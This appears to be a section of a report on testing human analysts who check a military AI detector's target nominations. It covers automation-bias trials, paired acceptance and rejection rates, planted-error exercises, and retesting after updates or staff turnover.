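Longer training doesn't fully protect people either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

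The doctors with faulty advice scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients with unaltered advice, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so some doctors may not have seen the errors.

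The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so it doesn't show that the training was useless. A chatbot can also help trained doctors. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained doctors completed a similar exercise, and those with a chatbot scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without. But the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have overlooked or rejected some of its good advice.

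Warnings about individual cases may help more than general caution. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half of the doctors saw the chatbot's overall accuracy on a standard test. For each patient, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers produced by asking three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the overall figure from the effect of the traffic light.

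No study here compares trained and untrained people using the same faulty system, which is the experiment an army most needs. To run one cheaply, an army could have half of its new launcher analysts spend an hour learning how neural networks work while the other half study 100 of the detector's mistakes, and then give both groups the same test. Until someone does this, a certificate from a general AI course is poor evidence that an analyst can catch a false nomination.

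### Two rates instead of one score

A test of appropriate reliance should measure two rates:

- **Correct acceptance:** the share of correct nominations that the analyst accepts.
- **Correct rejection:** the share of false nominations that the analyst rejects.

A single score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose two analysts each check 100 nominations from an area where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, so that 84 are correct and 16 are false:

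| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations accepted | 83 of 84 (99%) | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| False nominations rejected | 4 of 16 (25%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Right decisions overall | 87% | 86% |
| **False nominations that pass** | **12** | **4** |

Analyst A has the higher score but accepts three times as many false targets. Someone who accepted every nomination without looking would score 84%, only three points below A's 87%.

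The army would soon notice the difference between the two analysts if it moved them to an area where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. Of every 100 nominations there, about 32 are correct and 68 false. If each analyst passed correct and false nominations at the same rates as before, A would decide correctly on 49 of the 100 and pass 51 false ones, while B would decide correctly on 79 and pass 17 false ones.

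Adding the two rates is a quick way to spot an analyst who isn't checking. An analyst who accepts everything gets 100% + 0%, and one who tosses a coin gets 50% + 50%. Any analyst whose rates add up to about 100% isn't distinguishing launchers from lorries. A's rates add up to 124% and B's to 163%.

Each rate needs its own pass mark, because the two kinds of mistake cause different harm. The test also needs enough false nominations. B's 12 rejections out of 16 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%. With 38 out of 50, the range is still wide but narrows to about 62% to 87%.

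### Testing whether people can use what they know

**Spotting planted errors** is the most direct test for an analyst. The order of the images matters, because people may relax after the AI gives a run of correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

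A test for launcher analysts should begin with a long run of correct nominations, because otherwise it may measure how well they check when they are already suspicious. Analysts who know they are being tested will probably be more alert anyway, so examiners should also plant false nominations in ordinary shifts and use those results. At two per shift, each analyst would face 50 in 25 shifts.

**Predicting the detector's mistakes** shows whether an analyst has a good mental model of it. The examiner shows an image without the detector's answer and asks whether the detector will get it right. Predicting only the detector's answer is too easy a test. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula helped people predict the model's price but not correct its mistakes. The examiner should again count two rates, because if the detector is right on 84% of the images, an analyst who always predicts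 success will score 84%.

An exercise is the best way to test whether analysts know when to stop using the detector. For example, snow might begin to fall in the images after the detector's thirtieth nomination, and the examiner would count how many more nominations the analyst accepts before reporting the snow. In a second exercise the weather stays clear, because an analyst who stops every time would pass the first without understanding when to stop. After stopping, the analysts should carry on for an hour without the detector. If they can't, the unit has no real alternative when the detector fails.

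Other roles need different tests:

| Role | Test | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Study ten launchers that the detector missed | Finds a common cause and predicts new images that will also fail |
| Integrator | Run the system while an examiner secretly compresses the images | Notices the change and stops the feed before analysts rely on it |
| Commander | Plan a search, then receive a forecast of snow | Changes the limits or suspends the search without prompting |
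| Risk owner | Compare two reports that both claim 95% success, one on 400 launchers and one on 400 pictures of the same 16 | Picks the stronger report and says why |

Since nobody can examine the public, the army can test its announcements instead. It could show a few hundred people its public description of the detector and ask them how many of every 100 vehicles that pass the human check are not launchers. If most answer one or two and the true figure is 41, the army should rewrite the description.

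### How knowledge goes out of date

An analyst who passes every test in March may know much less about the system in use in September. At the end of August 2026, for example, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Someone who had learned which questions Gemini tended to get wrong had no reason to expect the other two models to fail on the same ones.

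Moving to a new area can have the same effect without any change to the software. Analysts who move from a desert to a wheat-growing region may never have seen the farm machinery that the detector mistakes for launchers there. They may also be used to most nominations being correct, and will need time to adjust if most are now false.

People also leave. If a quarter of a unit's analysts move on every three months, only about a third of the original group will be there after a year (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). A commander who remembers that the unit passed may be relying on a test that most of the current analysts never took. Test results should therefore be recorded for each analyst, along with the version of the detector on which they passed.

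Systems that keep learning after deployment are the hardest case, though most AI systems learn only from a fixed set of training data. Certification shows that a system met its requirements under particular conditions at a particular time. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that certification means less once the system has adapted to new data. An enemy could also use camouflage or deception to influence what the system learns.

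Even without an enemy, the detector could learn its analysts' mistakes. Suppose it retrained every night on their decisions, and they wrongly accepted most pipe lorries as launchers. It would learn to give pipe lorries higher scores, which would give the analysts even more reason to accept them. The analysts and the software would agree more often, and a careless manager might take this as a sign that both were improving.

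The UK Ministry of Defence allows for training in which people and AI learn from each other, but requires each team's overall behaviour to be assured case by case. It would be simpler not to let the launcher detector learn during operations. The developers could collect the images, have independent experts label them, and release a new version only after testing it.

### When a better version makes the team worse

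Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI system can make a team perform worse, even when the new version is more accurate. The earlier example of two versions shows how large this effect could be once the analysts are included.

Version 1.3 made 100 mistakes on 1,000 test images. Suppose analysts know these mistakes well and catch 90% of them, so only ten get through. Version 1.4 makes 25 of the old mistakes and 45 new ones. If the analysts don't yet know to check for those, the result is:

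| | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4, before retraining | Version 1.4, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's mistakes | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Old mistakes that get through | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| New mistakes that get through | – | 45 | 4.5 |
| **Team's mistakes** | **10** | **47.5** | **7** |

With the update, the detector makes 30% fewer mistakes, but the team makes almost five times as many. Once the analysts catch 90% of the new mistakes too, the update is an improvement. If they catch fewer than about 83%, the army would be better off keeping version 1.3.

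Real analysts would probably catch some of the new mistakes without being warned, so the true effect is likely to be smaller. The army can measure it by having analysts work through the same images with each version. The ministry already requires teams to involve users in testing updates, so the army could do this then.

Developers can also reduce the problem when they train a new version. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. This may make the new version slightly less accurate, but the analysts would have fewer new mistakes to learn.

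### When to test again

The ministry requires teams to monitor the detector's performance and the conditions in which it operates. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Its paragraphs on updates require new tests of the software, but they don't specifically require new tests of the people who use it. A unit could set its own triggers, with time limits that suit its work:

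| Trigger | Who takes a test | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the detector | Every analyst and the handler, before the unit installs it | Images that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right |
| A new area or season | Analysts and the commander | Local lookalikes, the expected share of false nominations, and untested conditions |
| A new sensor, screen or processor | The integrator, then the analysts | Changes in image quality and in what the display means |
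| A new arrival | That person, before working unsupervised | The full test for the role |
| A return after eight weeks away | That person | A short test with planted errors |
| The detector flags far more or far fewer vehicles than expected | The analysts, once someone has found the cause | Whatever has changed |
| A serious mistake or near miss | Every unit with the same version | The same case, with the details disguised |
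| Six months without any other trigger | Everyone | New images, and questions checked for outdated answers |

If an analyst spends 220 seconds fully checking each image, 20 images take about 75 minutes. Twelve analysts would need about 15 hours in total for each new version, less than half the hours a team of four works in one eight-hour shift. Monthly updates would be manageable, but if the supplier releases a new version every week, the unit should group the changes and install them together.

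If a unit can't wait, for instance because the old version has a security flaw, it can install the new version immediately but use it only to guide reconnaissance until enough analysts have passed.
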